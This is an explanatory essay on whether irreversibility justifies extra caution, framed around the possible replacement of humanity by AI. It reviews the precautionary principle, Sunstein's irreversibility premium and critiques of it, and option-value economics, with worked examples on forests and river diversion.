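# Is every choice irreversible? Irreversibility as a reason for caution about AI succession

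## What irreversibility and AI succession mean here

An irreversible step is one that nobody can undo. The extinction of a species is the standard example, and death is the most familiar one. People usually want more evidence of safety, more time to think, or a larger expected gain before an irreversible step than before one they could take back. Environmental lawyers and economists have argued for decades over whether irreversibility justifies these extra demands. The same argument now comes up over a much larger step, AI succession, which is the possible replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence.

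It is hard to separate a harm's irreversibility from its size. Permanent harms tend to be large, if only because they last longer, and almost everyone accepts that larger harms call for more care. For example, someone who loses a leg suffers for more years than someone who breaks one. The dispute is over whether permanence still counts against a loss after its size and duration have been taken into account.

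### The precautionary principle

The best-known legal text on irreversible harm is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The United Nations climate convention (1992) contains a nearly identical clause, but it uses "should not" where the declaration uses "shall not", and it adds that climate policies should secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost.

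The precautionary principle is a family of such rules, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to guard against serious or irreversible harm.

Read literally, the "or" in the Rio wording makes irreversibility a trigger separate from seriousness, so the rule applies to a permanent loss even when the loss is modest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a rival rule from the philosopher David Resnik, under which people should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Resnik treats reversibility as one of the factors that determine how serious a threat is, so a trivial but permanent loss would not trigger his rule. That seems closer to common sense, since every quarry removes rock permanently and few people think this alone calls for special caution. But the rule does not specify how much irreversibility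 adds to seriousness, and someone who thinks it adds nothing could accept the rest of the rule unchanged.

Some supporters of precaution leave irreversibility out altogether. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and wrote a version of the precautionary principle that applies to any threat of harm to human health or the environment. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and requires an open and democratic process. It is stronger than the Rio version, which only removes an excuse for inaction, but it does not use the word "irreversible". So someone can support strong precaution without thinking that irreversible steps deserve separate treatment, and a general defence of precaution does not settle whether they do.

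The Rio clause also leaves open much of what a government should do. Officials need not wait for proof before they act, but the clause gives not even a rough guide to how much more they should spend because a harm is permanent.

### The irreversibility premium

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) used the term "irreversibility premium" for a willingness to spend more on precautions or preparation. More exactly, the premium is the extra amount a decision-maker should give up to avoid or postpone a step because it cannot be undone.

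Suppose a town would be right to spend £10 million to remove a pollution risk to a lake that it could clean up if it were polluted. A second lake faces a risk with the same expected damage, but nobody could ever clean it up. If the town would be right to spend £12 million on the second lake, the extra £2 million is the premium. Someone who thinks irreversibility is never a reason for anything holds that the premium should be zero. As Sunstein points out, the premium need not be money. It can also be the effort a precaution takes or the benefits given up for it.

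Sunstein has consistently defended a limited premium. It depends on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it applies where regulators are unsure how large or how likely an irreversible loss is. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) advised regulators in that position to buy an "option" to prevent the harm at a later date. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) described a premium that people pay to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in.

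Paying the premium can mean acting early or holding back. On climate change, Sunstein contrasts two attitudes, "act, then learn" and "wait and learn". People who favour waiting want research first and large cuts in emissions only once the evidence of serious harm is clearer. People who worry about irreversibility want some of the cuts now, because certain greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries and a later generation may find the damage impossible or very expensive to reverse. Caution here means early and costly action. With the replacement of humanity, the cautious course is to hold off and learn in the meantime. In both cases the decision-maker gives something up today to keep a choice available later.

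### Three senses of "irreversible"

The word "irreversibility" causes trouble because people use it to mean quite different things. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguished three senses that bear on writing about sustainable development and precaution: thermodynamic, medical and economic. For each, he asked what sort of thing the word applies to, and whether it only describes that thing or also judges it as better or worse. The everyday examples that follow are not Manson's.

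The melting of an ice cube is irreversible in the thermodynamic sense. The water can be refrozen, but the freezer uses electricity and gives off heat, so the cube and its surroundings together never return to their original state. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) draw on Manson and treat this sense as a neutral scientific concept. They note that it applies everywhere, since no real process is completely reversible. It is therefore useless for sorting decisions, because every decision is irreversible in this sense.

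In the medical sense, a cut finger can heal even if it keeps a thin scar for life and so never returns to its exact earlier condition. Doctors judge it by a standard of health, which requires the finger to work but allows a faint scar. A hand permanently paralysed by a stroke will never meet that standard, so the damage is irreversible. Because this judgement depends on an idea of what a healthy body is like, the medical sense of irreversibility seems partly evaluative.

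The economic sense is harder to place. A restaurant owner fits an expensive kitchen into an oddly shaped room and then closes the business. A builder could strip the kitchen out in a week, but the money will not come back, because no other room would take the fittings. Economists call this a sunk cost, an expense that nobody can recover once someone has made it. How much of the money the owner gets back is a matter of fact. But people also call a change economically irreversible when they could physically undo it and the price is too high, as with poisoned sediment that engineers could in principle dredge from a lake bed. "Too high" is a judgement about what the clean lake is worth, and to that extent this sense is partly evaluative as well. (The reasoning about the medical and economic senses rests on the examples, not on Manson's authority.)

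Environmental scientists switch between these uses more often than one might expect. Buhr and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantive part, and found that 74.7% explicitly defined neither term. They concluded that "irreversible" has become what philosophers call a thick concept in this field, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Even careful definitions leave room for choice. In its fifth assessment report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, compared the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to reach its disturbed state. In the sixth, it compared recovery time with "the time scale of interest" instead. Under the newer definition, a change that takes 2,000 years to reverse naturally is irreversible if the time scale of interest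 is a century, but reversible if it is millions of years.

### Irreversible for whom

That suggests asking whose interests set the standard. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, built their whole definition around the question. They began from the requirement that a useful definition must not make every change irreversible, as it would if the mere passing of time were enough, and must not make every change reversible either, as it would if people could assume unlimited time, energy and resources. Their solution was to say that a change is always irreversible for some party, which may be one person or all of humanity. It has to meet three conditions:

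- The party can expect the effects to last for its own lifetime or longer.
- The party lacks the means to undo the effects and has no way to acquire them.
- The change destroys something that the party has reason to think nothing could substitute for, or creates something that the party has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

Their main example is a set of 99-year land leases from the Tanzanian government to foreign investors. The leases can certainly be irreversible for the smallholders who farmed the land, though they may not be for the country.

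Under this definition, an irreversible change need not be a harm. Pols and Romijn give education as an example of a lasting change that may well be an improvement, so anyone who wants extra caution before irreversible steps has to explain why it should apply before anyone knows whether the change is bad. The third condition also explicitly involves values, because whether a party has lost something without substitute depends partly on how it values the thing. A replacement may serve people who value a tower or a species only for what it does, but not people who value that particular tower or species.

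### AI succession and the long reflection

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by AI systems as the beings who inhabit or direct the future. AI systems might make all the large decisions while people go on living in comfort, with no say over where the world is heading. Or there might be no people left at all, only artificial beings. The change could come by force, by a deliberate decision, or through a long run of private choices in which people come to regard AI systems as their descendants and stop having children. Some of these outcomes would be harder to undo than others. A government that has handed its decisions to machines might conceivably take them back, but humanity could not reverse its own extinction.

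This report tests the argument that humanity should delay AI succession because it may be permanent and nobody yet knows how good the successors would be. They might have rich experiences and admirable aims, or no experiences at all, and present methods cannot settle which. If succession turned out to be a mistake, there might be nobody both willing and able to correct it, whereas humanity could wait and still go ahead later if the successors turned out to be worth having.

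Uncertainty alone would not justify caution about AI succession, because people take uncertain steps every day and are often right to. The permanence of succession has to justify an irreversibility premium, meaning the benefits succession might have brought sooner that humanity gives up to keep the choice open. The argument also assumes that waiting would teach humanity something useful and that succession would still be possible later.

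The most ambitious version of this caution is the proposal for a long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before taking steps that settle the far future. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have written in favour of it. The proposal does not presuppose that succession would be bad, since a person could expect the reflection to end in a decision for AI successors and still want it to come first. Some people who argue publicly about succession hold roughly this view. They don't rule out succession altogether, but they want a great deal of thought before any change that nobody could reverse.

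Others reject the argument, for opposite reasons. The computer scientist Richard Sutton regards succession as inevitable and has urged people to prepare for it rather than resist it. Some people think humanity should never give way to machines, however good the machines are. They do not object to waiting, but they reject "not yet" as an answer because it leaves open the possibility that succession could be acceptable later.

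There is also a disagreement about irreversibility in general, apart from AI. The political philosopher Kai Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, gives three reasons for trying to avoid some irreversible losses: prudence under uncertainty, people's concern for certain goods beyond their own lifetimes, and possible duties to future generations. Critics answer that time runs only one way, so every choice is irreversible, and calling a choice irreversible gives no reason to take special care with it. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, grants that any loss is irreversible in this sense but does not conclude that the idea is worthless.

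## The objection that every choice is irreversible

If every choice is irreversible, irreversibility cannot distinguish one choice from another, so it cannot justify applying an irreversibility premium to some choices and not others. The best material for this ubiquity objection comes from Sunstein, most of it in a few pages of his 2008 essay, although he was preparing to argue for a limited premium. Those pages contain four arguments, and one of them can fail without undermining the rest.

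### Time runs one way

In one sense, Sunstein writes, all losses are irreversible, "simply because time is linear". If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can work tomorrow, but that will use up tomorrow's hours, and he will never get this afternoon back. In another of Sunstein's examples, a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years. Nobody gets the oil in the years when they otherwise would have, and later drilling can't change that.

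The Alaskan case matters more than the tennis case because the permanent loss comes from caution. Waiting to drill is a permanent loss for someone who would have heated a house with that oil, although opponents of the wells usually say that drilling is the irreversible option and that waiting leaves both options open. Delaying AI succession would likewise mean losing whatever good the successors might have done in the meantime. A critic can therefore say that nobody ever chooses between a reversible option and an irreversible one, since every option involves some permanent loss.

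### The description of the act

Whether an act counts as irreversible also depends on how people describe it. Any act is irreversible by definition if they describe it narrowly enough, as exactly what it is and does. A couple who spends July in Greece can do something different next summer, so the act is reversible if it is described as "taking a summer holiday". It is irreversible if it is described as "spending that July in Greece", because they can't spend that month again. Sunstein makes the same point about marriage. Even where divorce is easy, a divorced couple will always have been married for those years. Similarly, if a government builds a highway in upstate New York in May, a later government can tear it up but can't change what happened on that land that May.

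Whether a choice counts as reversible can depend on how broadly it is described. This is a problem for the obvious reply to the point about time, that some choices are mostly reversible and others are not. Someone who calls the highway reversible and an extinction irreversible has described the highway broadly, as a use of land that could change, and the extinction narrowly, as the end of that particular species. A critic could instead describe the extinction as a fall in the number of species on Earth, which evolution might make good in a few million years, and the highway as the loss of that May, which cannot return. Sunstein observes that rocks and refrigerators are like living creatures in this respect, since a destroyed refrigerator never comes back, even if you can buy another. The critic suspects that people first decide which losses they mind and then pick the description under which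 those losses are permanent.

### Size may do all the work

Sunstein writes that a permanent change must, at a minimum, be for the worse and reach a certain magnitude before it can justify expensive precautions. The loss of a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. Sunstein says much the same about the loss of a tiny forest with no wildlife and about a minuscule but permanent change in the world's temperature.

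Where permanence does seem to matter, the size of the harm may explain why. Pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, and saying that this is because the dead do not recover may just be another way of saying that death is a bigger harm than illness. Sunstein also doubts that a clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible. People who will pay enough can often return developed land to its original state, and can even restore lost forests. On this view, irreversibility is "a kind of amplifier", and a principle about irreversible harm is part of a principle about significant or catastrophic harm.

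A critic can go further and argue that the premium for irreversibility counts the same loss twice. If a doctor has already counted forty years of disability from a paralysed hand, the fact that the paralysis is permanent adds no further loss.

### Irreversible losses on every side

A country trying to burn less coal and oil may build more nuclear plants, which could also do irreversible harm. China has defended nuclear power as a way to combat climate change. So a rule that governments should avoid irreversible environmental harm could count against both fossil fuels and one of their main replacements.

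A power company's spending on equipment to cut its emissions is also irreversible, because it is a sunk cost. Economists use the idea broadly, so even a car or an office computer is not a fully reversible purchase, because it usually resells for much less than the buyer paid. A bond or a bank deposit is reversible. Someone who makes an irreversible investment gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed the decision, and this seems to apply to a new smokestack filter as much as to a new coal mine.

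For that reason, people who agree about what is irreversible can draw opposite conclusions. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that even shallow cuts in emissions now would give us the option of slowing global warming more cheaply later. Others have concluded that uncertainty and irreversibility call for investing less in cutting greenhouse gases, because the investment might be an irreversible mistake. The economist Anthony Fisher, whom Sunstein quotes, thought that in the abstract it was not clear which conclusion the argument supported. Sunstein comments that "we are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility".

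### The paralysis charge

The argument about losses on every side is a special case of Sunstein's earlier complaint about precaution in general. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. He used "strong form" to mean a rule that requires regulation whenever a risk to health, safety or the environment is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

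One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the permitted level from 50 parts per billion to 10. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the longer version of his argument, gives the figures. In the worst case, the old limit might kill more than 100 people a year. The new one would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. A strongly precautionary official would seem bound to choose the new limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close local water systems and drive people to private wells with even more arsenic in them. There is also evidence, which Sunstein treats as disputed, that costly regulation kills people by making them poorer. The estimates he cites range from one death for every $7 million spent to one for every $50 million. At one death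 per $7 million, spending $200 million could kill nearly 30 people. The same official would therefore have to reject the new limit as well.

Testing medicines has the same structure. Long trials protect people from dangerous drugs but also withhold good drugs from patients who will die without them. Sunstein asks whether requiring long trials or releasing drugs sooner is the precautionary policy.

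Other critics had made similar arguments. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose *Searching for Safety* (1988) Sunstein cites, explained how attempts to secure safety can increase danger. The legal scholar Frank Cross wrote in 1996 that the principle could have perverse effects. Sunstein found much of Cross's argument convincing, but he thought the strong principle led in no direction at all, rather than in a bad one.

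If so, it is odd that so many people find it helpful. Sunstein's explanation is that they see only some of the risks. People dislike losses much more than they like gains of the same size, so they notice when things get worse than they are now, but not when a benefit never arrives. That may also explain why most people see a felled forest as an irreversible loss, but not five years without Alaskan oil. But a possible explanation of the intuition doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

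The paralysis charge is also narrower than its title suggests. Sunstein called weak versions of the precautionary principle "unobjectionable and important", and he counted the Rio clause among them. The Wingspread statement, which he treated as a strong version, never mentions irreversibility. So the charge alone does not refute the Rio clause, the best-known legal rule about irreversible harm.

### Whether the conclusion follows

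Every act can be irreversible in some respect without all acts being equally irreversible. Every car journey carries some risk of a fatal crash, but drunk driving still deserves special attention. The ubiquity objection therefore needs the stronger claim that all acts are equally irreversible, or a reason why we cannot compare degrees of irreversibility. Without either, its defenders have to rely on the argument about size and say that the degree makes no difference.

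The stronger claim is hard to believe. After playing tennis, Jones can still do nearly everything he could have done before, only an afternoon later, whereas no amount of money will let a birdwatcher see a species again once its last bird has died. Sunstein does not claim that the two are equally irreversible either. He suggests that reversibility is a continuum based on how much it would cost to restore what was there, which allows the two cases to be far apart.

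The argument about descriptions is a better reason for doubting that people can compare how irreversible choices are. Under the narrowest description, the holiday and the extinction are equally irreversible, since neither that July nor that bird's death will happen again. But they differ in what the people affected can still do afterwards, because the couple can go to Norway next year. The objection is true of every choice only because it uses the one level of detail at which all choices are equally irreversible, and someone deciding what to do has no reason to use that level.

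A broader description also needs defending. If one of the couple is dying, that July may be their last chance to travel together, and missing it is a permanent loss in a way that it would not be for their neighbours. The possibility that evolution will fill the gap in a few million years does not help the birdwatcher either. Which later possibilities count depends on what people have reason to care about, so any ranking of acts by irreversibility will contain value judgements, as Pols and Romijn's definition explicitly does. People will dispute such a ranking at the margins, but they also dispute the severity of injuries and still agree that a broken neck is worse than a broken toe, although putting numbers on the ranking is harder.

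The remaining argument, about size, is compatible with all of this, but the wisdom tooth shows only that permanence is not enough by itself to justify caution. Permanence could still strengthen the case for caution, just as a judge may pass a longer sentence because of a previous conviction, even though that conviction is not a new crime. To show that permanence adds nothing, a critic would need to compare two losses of the same expected size, only one of which people could reverse, and show that nobody has more reason to avoid the permanent one. The two lakes in the earlier example are such a pair. If the town will never learn anything more about what a clean lake is worth, the critic may well be right. If it might learn more, economists can show by calculation that being able to change course has value in itself.

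### When the risks are unequal

Defenders of precaution reply that even when there are irreversible losses on all sides, the losses are often far from equal. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American organisation that supports strong environmental regulation, made this argument during the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, in reply to a *Wall Street Journal* editorial. It accepted that in choosing between offshore wells and nuclear plants, officials must weigh risks on both sides. But it said that energy conservation could replace a significant number of offshore wells, and that this choice involved a threat of catastrophic and irreversible harm on one side and "no appreciable risk on the other". It compared precaution to walking round a dark pool that might be quicksand, which is sensible as long as the detour isn't life-threatening too.

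"No appreciable risk" slightly understates the downside. Insulating a house costs money that the owner will not fully recover, and some people would have to give up journeys. But the reply requires only a large difference between the losses on each side, and there is one between the price of insulation and a fishery that may never come back.

The Center also quoted the Rio clause correctly, with "serious or irreversible damage", but then slipped and described the principle as covering only "serious and irreversible harm". Under the second wording, losing a wisdom tooth could never trigger precaution, because the loss is irreversible but not serious. The Center had in effect conceded part of the argument about size without losing anything it cared about.

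Sunstein had anticipated the reply about unequal risks eight years earlier. He wrote that a defender might say the dangers of global warming are far greater than the dangers of cutting greenhouse gases. He thought this factual judgement was controversial, but he did not object to the form of the argument. He called it a step towards a "sensible and substantial refashioning of the principle", under which officials would weigh all the risks against each other. On this point, he and the Center are closer than their tone suggests.

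An irreversibility premium does not paralyse officials who are weighing risks, because they can subtract one option's premium from the other's. Paralysis comes from rules that forbid both options. Suppose a government should give up an extra £3 billion to avoid the irreversible harms of coal and an extra £1 billion to avoid those of nuclear power. Other things being equal, it has reason to pay up to £2 billion more for nuclear power. The calculation may be very hard in practice, and the two premiums might cancel, but it still makes sense when both options carry irreversible losses.

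### The incoherence charge

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection to precaution, arguing that anyone who uses it as a rule for choosing between actions will violate other reasonable conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem rejected the premises of Peterson's proof in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017).

Peterson divides outcomes into fatal and non-fatal. "Fatal" here means only "bad enough to trigger precaution", and Boyer-Kassem notes that such outcomes are typically irreversible, like deaths and extinctions. Peterson then offers a minimal precautionary rule. Where two acts might lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and neither likelihood is negligible, prefer the act that is less likely to do so, provided the difference is large enough. He proves that this rule is inconsistent with three other conditions taken together:

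- **Dominance.** If one act does at least as well as another however the world turns out, nobody should prefer the other.
- **Total order.** Preferences between acts are complete, asymmetric and transitive, so they form a consistent ranking.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better non-fatal outcome, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.

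Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list. For example, the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise. He also objects to the Archimedean condition, which assumes that people can trade fatal risks against ordinary benefits. Peterson's description of precaution rules out such trades, so the conflict between the two is unsurprising.

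His remaining objection is to Peterson's minimal rule, which considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant with two ways of stopping the leak, either of which might kill them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first method has a 10% chance of killing the team in a single scenario, while the second could kill them in five scenarios, each with a probability of about 4%. Someone following the rule would compare 10% with 4% and choose the second method. A cautious person would add up the five scenarios, get about 20%, and choose the first.

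Boyer-Kassem did not write this example as a reply to Sunstein, but it bears on the charge that precaution is paralyzing. Both methods carry a plausible risk of irreversible harm, yet a cautious person still knows which to choose. A precautionary rule that compares likelihoods can therefore guide a choice when both options carry fatal risks, at least when the outcomes are equally bad.

Boyer-Kassem's attack on the Archimedean condition is less useful to anyone who wants a limited premium. He defends precaution by supposing that no ordinary benefit, however large, could make up for a fatal outcome. Someone who would pay £12 million to protect a lake, but not £12 billion, accepts the kind of trade-off he rules out. He writes that he has shown only that Peterson's argument against the precautionary principle fails, and he offers the principle's coherence as a conjecture.

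### What Sunstein concludes

After all four arguments, Sunstein still keeps an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. He thinks that special precautions may be justified when restoration is impossible or very costly, that it often makes sense to buy an option that preserves flexibility, and that the loss of cherished and distinctive goods deserves particular attention. He admits that there is no algorithm for applying the principle. The Center for Progressive Reform had reservations about his appointment to run the White House office that reviews regulations, but it pointed out that he had accepted in an earlier book that cost-benefit analysis might be the wrong tool for irreversible losses.

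He also argues that when there are losses on every side, they can be weighed against each other. On climate change, he weighs the sunk cost of cutting emissions against the lasting damage from failing to cut them, and concludes that there is good reason to accept the cost.

He does put limits on the principle. Later generations will probably be richer and know more, so they may handle some problems better, and heavy spending now could leave them with less to spend. Waiting can also take choices away from them, though, as it does when a species dies out. The burden of keeping an option open may fall on the people least able to bear it. Poor countries, for example, may have the most to gain from genetically modified crops that richer ones want to hold back. Flexibility is also sometimes bad. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast because he did not trust the choice he would make when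 he heard the Sirens. People who think humanity should never give way to machines might reason like Ulysses and give something up to close off the option of AI succession altogether.

Sunstein thinks irreversible harm has a second defensible meaning besides the loss of option value, which is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive. He writes that this second meaning does not support any particular policy and only requires people to think about such losses in the right way. His premium is therefore based on option value alone, and its proper size "depends on the details".

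## Irreversibility as the loss of later choices

People often have to decide before they know as much as they would like, and they can use what they learn afterwards only if they can undo the decision. Economists built an account of irreversibility on this idea. They call a step irreversible when it removes choices that somebody could otherwise have made later, and they call the value of keeping those choices the irreversibility premium.

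### The two-period model

The account began with two papers from 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, on the assumption that the damage from logging would be permanent. Claude Henry published a very similar result in the same year and called it the "irreversibility effect". Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, later set out the reasoning in a few steps:

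1. There are two periods, now and later. In each of them, the owner of some wild land can preserve it or develop it.
2. Development is permanent. An owner who develops now has developed land later as well, while an owner who preserves now can still do either.
3. The owner knows what each choice would bring now but not what it would bring later. For example, a plant on the land might or might not yield a medicine.
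4. Between the two periods, the owner may find out.

To see what finding out is worth, imagine two owners who both preserve their land now. One of them will hear the news before choosing again, and the other won't. Let P be the later benefit of preserved land and D the later benefit of developed land. The owner without news can only compare expected values, which are averages of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The owner with news can pick whichever of P and D really is larger. The gap between what the two owners can expect is the quasi-option value:

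Quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here E[ ] means the expected value and max( ) means the larger of the two amounts. The land's yield in the first period is the same for both owners, so it cancels out. The OECD's manual for officials, *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, explains that the word "quasi" distinguishes this quantity from another "option value" in environmental economics, which arises only when people dislike risk.

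The quasi-option value is never negative, because an owner who gets news can always ignore it and choose as an owner without it would. It is zero if no possible news would change the choice. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the owner wants only the highest expected benefit, so even an owner who is indifferent to risk has a reason to give up some benefit now to keep the choice open.

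### A forest with two possible futures

Suppose that developing a forest would bring a gain of 15 now, compared with leaving it alone. Later, the developed forest will prove either better than a preserved one by 40 or worse by 60, and the odds are even. The owner will know which before choosing again. (The numbers are invented, and the units could be millions of pounds.)

Developing now is worth 5, which is 15 plus the average of 40 and −60. An owner who considers only developing now or never would therefore develop. But an owner who preserves the forest and waits for the news can develop it in the good case, gaining 40, and leave it alone in the bad case, gaining nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 20 on average, which is better than developing now.

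| | Development proves better | Development proves worse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now, permanently | 55 | −45 | 5 |
| Preserve now, choose later | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Develop now, if undoing it were free | 55 | 15 | 35 |

In the bottom row, the owner can develop at once and restore the forest at no cost if the news is bad, so that owner should not wait. The forest, the odds and the first-period gain are the same as in the top row, where the permanence of the development alone lowers the value of developing at once from 35 to 5.

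In the same example, an owner who would never learn anything should develop if the gain now is more than 10, the expected later loss. An owner who will learn should develop now only if the gain is more than 30. The difference of 20 is the premium, or quasi-option value, which development must offer because it is permanent.

Irreversibility can come in degrees in this example. If the owner could restore the forest at a cost of *c*, developing now would be worth 35 − *c*/2, because the owner would pay for restoration only in the bad case. Waiting is better if restoration costs more than 30, and developing at once is better if it costs less. The owner can therefore choose based on the cost of restoration, without deciding whether the loss of the forest is "really" irreversible.

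### What waiting gives up

An owner who waits never gets the 15 the forest would have yielded in the first period. That loss is as permanent as the loss of the afternoon Jones spent on the tennis court, and the ubiquity objection is right about it. But the table already includes it, since in both columns preserving the forest gives exactly 15 less than developing it would if the development could be undone. The 15 is an ordinary cost of waiting, and losing it doesn't remove any of the choices the owner has when the news arrives.

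Waiting leaves the owner able to preserve or develop later, while developing leaves only one of these options. A critic might object that waiting also closes off a choice, that of developing in the first period. But nobody who has heard the news can go back to the first period, whichever option they took, so this loss does not distinguish waiting from developing. Someone can therefore accept that every choice involves a permanent loss and still count the later choices that each option leaves.

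Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, had also conceded that many things besides extinction are irreversible, but said that decisions differ in whether people can make up for the consequences. An afternoon of lost work is usually easy to make up for. Fisher and Krutilla's example was an ecosystem whose species cycle nutrients, make soil and regulate fresh water. Fertiliser can replace some of this, at a cost, but they thought that nothing could replace some of the other services.

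Sometimes, though, waiting takes away a later choice. The land might go to another buyer, or the only people who know how to develop it might retire. If waiting has a probability *q* of destroying the chance to develop, its value is 20(1 − *q*), because the owner can act on good news only if the chance remains. The owner should wait if *q* is below 0.75 and develop now if it is above. For the couple in which one partner is dying, the chance of taking the same holiday next July may be close to zero. If so, missing this one is an irreversible loss on the economists' account too.

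The news may also fail to arrive. If the owner learns something with probability *r*, waiting is worth 20*r*, since without news the owner would leave the forest alone. Waiting is then better than going ahead only if *r* is more than one in four. If the owner also has an independent probability *q* of losing the opportunity, waiting is worth 20*r*(1 − *q*). When *r* and *q* are both one half, that comes to 5, the same as going ahead.

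*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an internet essay, makes the same points to people who use "keep our options open" as a slogan. Delay often reduces the total benefit gradually, and it can mean missing the opportunity altogether. Delay is better than acting now only if people expect to decide better later or expect the action to become more worthwhile. Someone who fears that delaying AI succession could make humanity lose the chance permanently is arguing, in these terms, that *q* is high.

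### Permanence when the expected harm is zero

Sunstein's doubt about seriousness was that permanence might matter only because permanent harms are bigger. The forest example does not fully resolve this doubt, because developing the forest has an expected later loss of 10, and a critic could say that this loss is the reason for caution. A cleaner example has no expected harm.

Suppose a town is considering diverting a river. The diversion would be worth either +10 or −10 a year for 20 years, with equal probability, and the residents would learn which after two years. A permanent diversion would be worth either 200 or −200 in total, so its expected value is zero. If the town can restore the river after two years, the good case is still worth 200 but the bad case loses only 20, so the expected value is 90. The town should therefore be willing to pay up to 90 more for a reversible diversion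 than for a permanent one, even though the permanent one has no expected harm.

The critic can reasonably reply that in the bad case, the permanent diversion does ten times as much damage because it lasts ten times as long. So perhaps the 90 comes from the duration of the harm, which is part of its size, and calling a diversion reversible just means that its harm is shorter.

We can test that by making the diversion short without making it reversible. Suppose the river will return to its old course after two years, whatever the town wants. The loss in the bad case is still only 20, but the gain in the good case is now only 20 too. The expected value is back to zero, the same as for a permanent diversion, compared with 90 for one that the town can choose to end. Shortening the harm gains nothing unless someone can end the change if it is bad and keep it if it is good.

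The critic could reasonably call the 90 part of the "size" of a permanent change. But then calculating that size requires knowing the change's effects, their probabilities, and what people could do about the effects once they had seen them. The defenders of an irreversibility premium were asking for that last part to be taken into account.

Whether the town should postpone a permanent diversion depends on whether it can learn how a diversion would turn out without making one. If the residents could find out in two years by watching a similar town downstream, they could wait and divert the river only if the news was good. With 18 years left, that option is worth half of 180, or 90 again. If they can find out only by diverting the river, they learn nothing by waiting and will have no more reason to divert it in two years than they have today.

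Fisher and Hanemann call it a "very important assumption" that learning does not depend on development. They defend it for wild land, where the uncertainty is mostly about what uses the species there might have, which people can learn through research without developing the land. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, the economist Christophe Charlier drops the assumption and considers a case where only an irreversible commitment brings new information. The case for holding back can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. If a government can learn how they behave in the wild only by releasing them, it cannot justify a delay on the grounds that it will learn more by waiting, though it may still have good reason to look for a smaller, reversible trial.

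### How large the premium is

Fisher and Hanemann applied the model to a partly real case. Researchers had found a wild, perennial relative of corn in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Fisher and Krutilla estimated very roughly that a successful hybrid of the two plants could save American farmers about $4 billion a year, since they would no longer have to prepare the ground and reseed. Clearing the land before anyone had found the plant would have destroyed that possibility.

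Fisher and Hanemann assumed that preserving the land had only a 25% chance of bringing any future benefit, while developing it had a 90% chance. Expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Preservation still had an option value of $328 million, because the plant might turn out to be worth more than the development. On these figures, development was worth starting only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million, a margin that an official who ignored the possibility of learning more later would not have required.

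The sum is substantial but small compared with the billions on either side, and it rests largely on assumed probabilities. There is little evidence from real decisions. The OECD manual describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation. But the premium mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. An official with a limited budget for analysis would have done better to spend it on those questions.

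Jay Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa and asked what it would take for them to commit to an improvement now when they could wait a year and learn more. This "commitment cost" was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvement. The survey had just 158 respondents, though, and it recorded only what they said they would pay. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested choices more directly and found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Their result suggests the idea is not foreign to ordinary decision-makers, although an experiment on what people choose cannot show that they are right to choose it.

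### Sunk investments

The model's reasoning also applies beyond forests. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied it to firms, arguing that a company considering a specialised factory should count the lost option of waiting as part of the factory's cost. Bernanke (1980) had similarly stated in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

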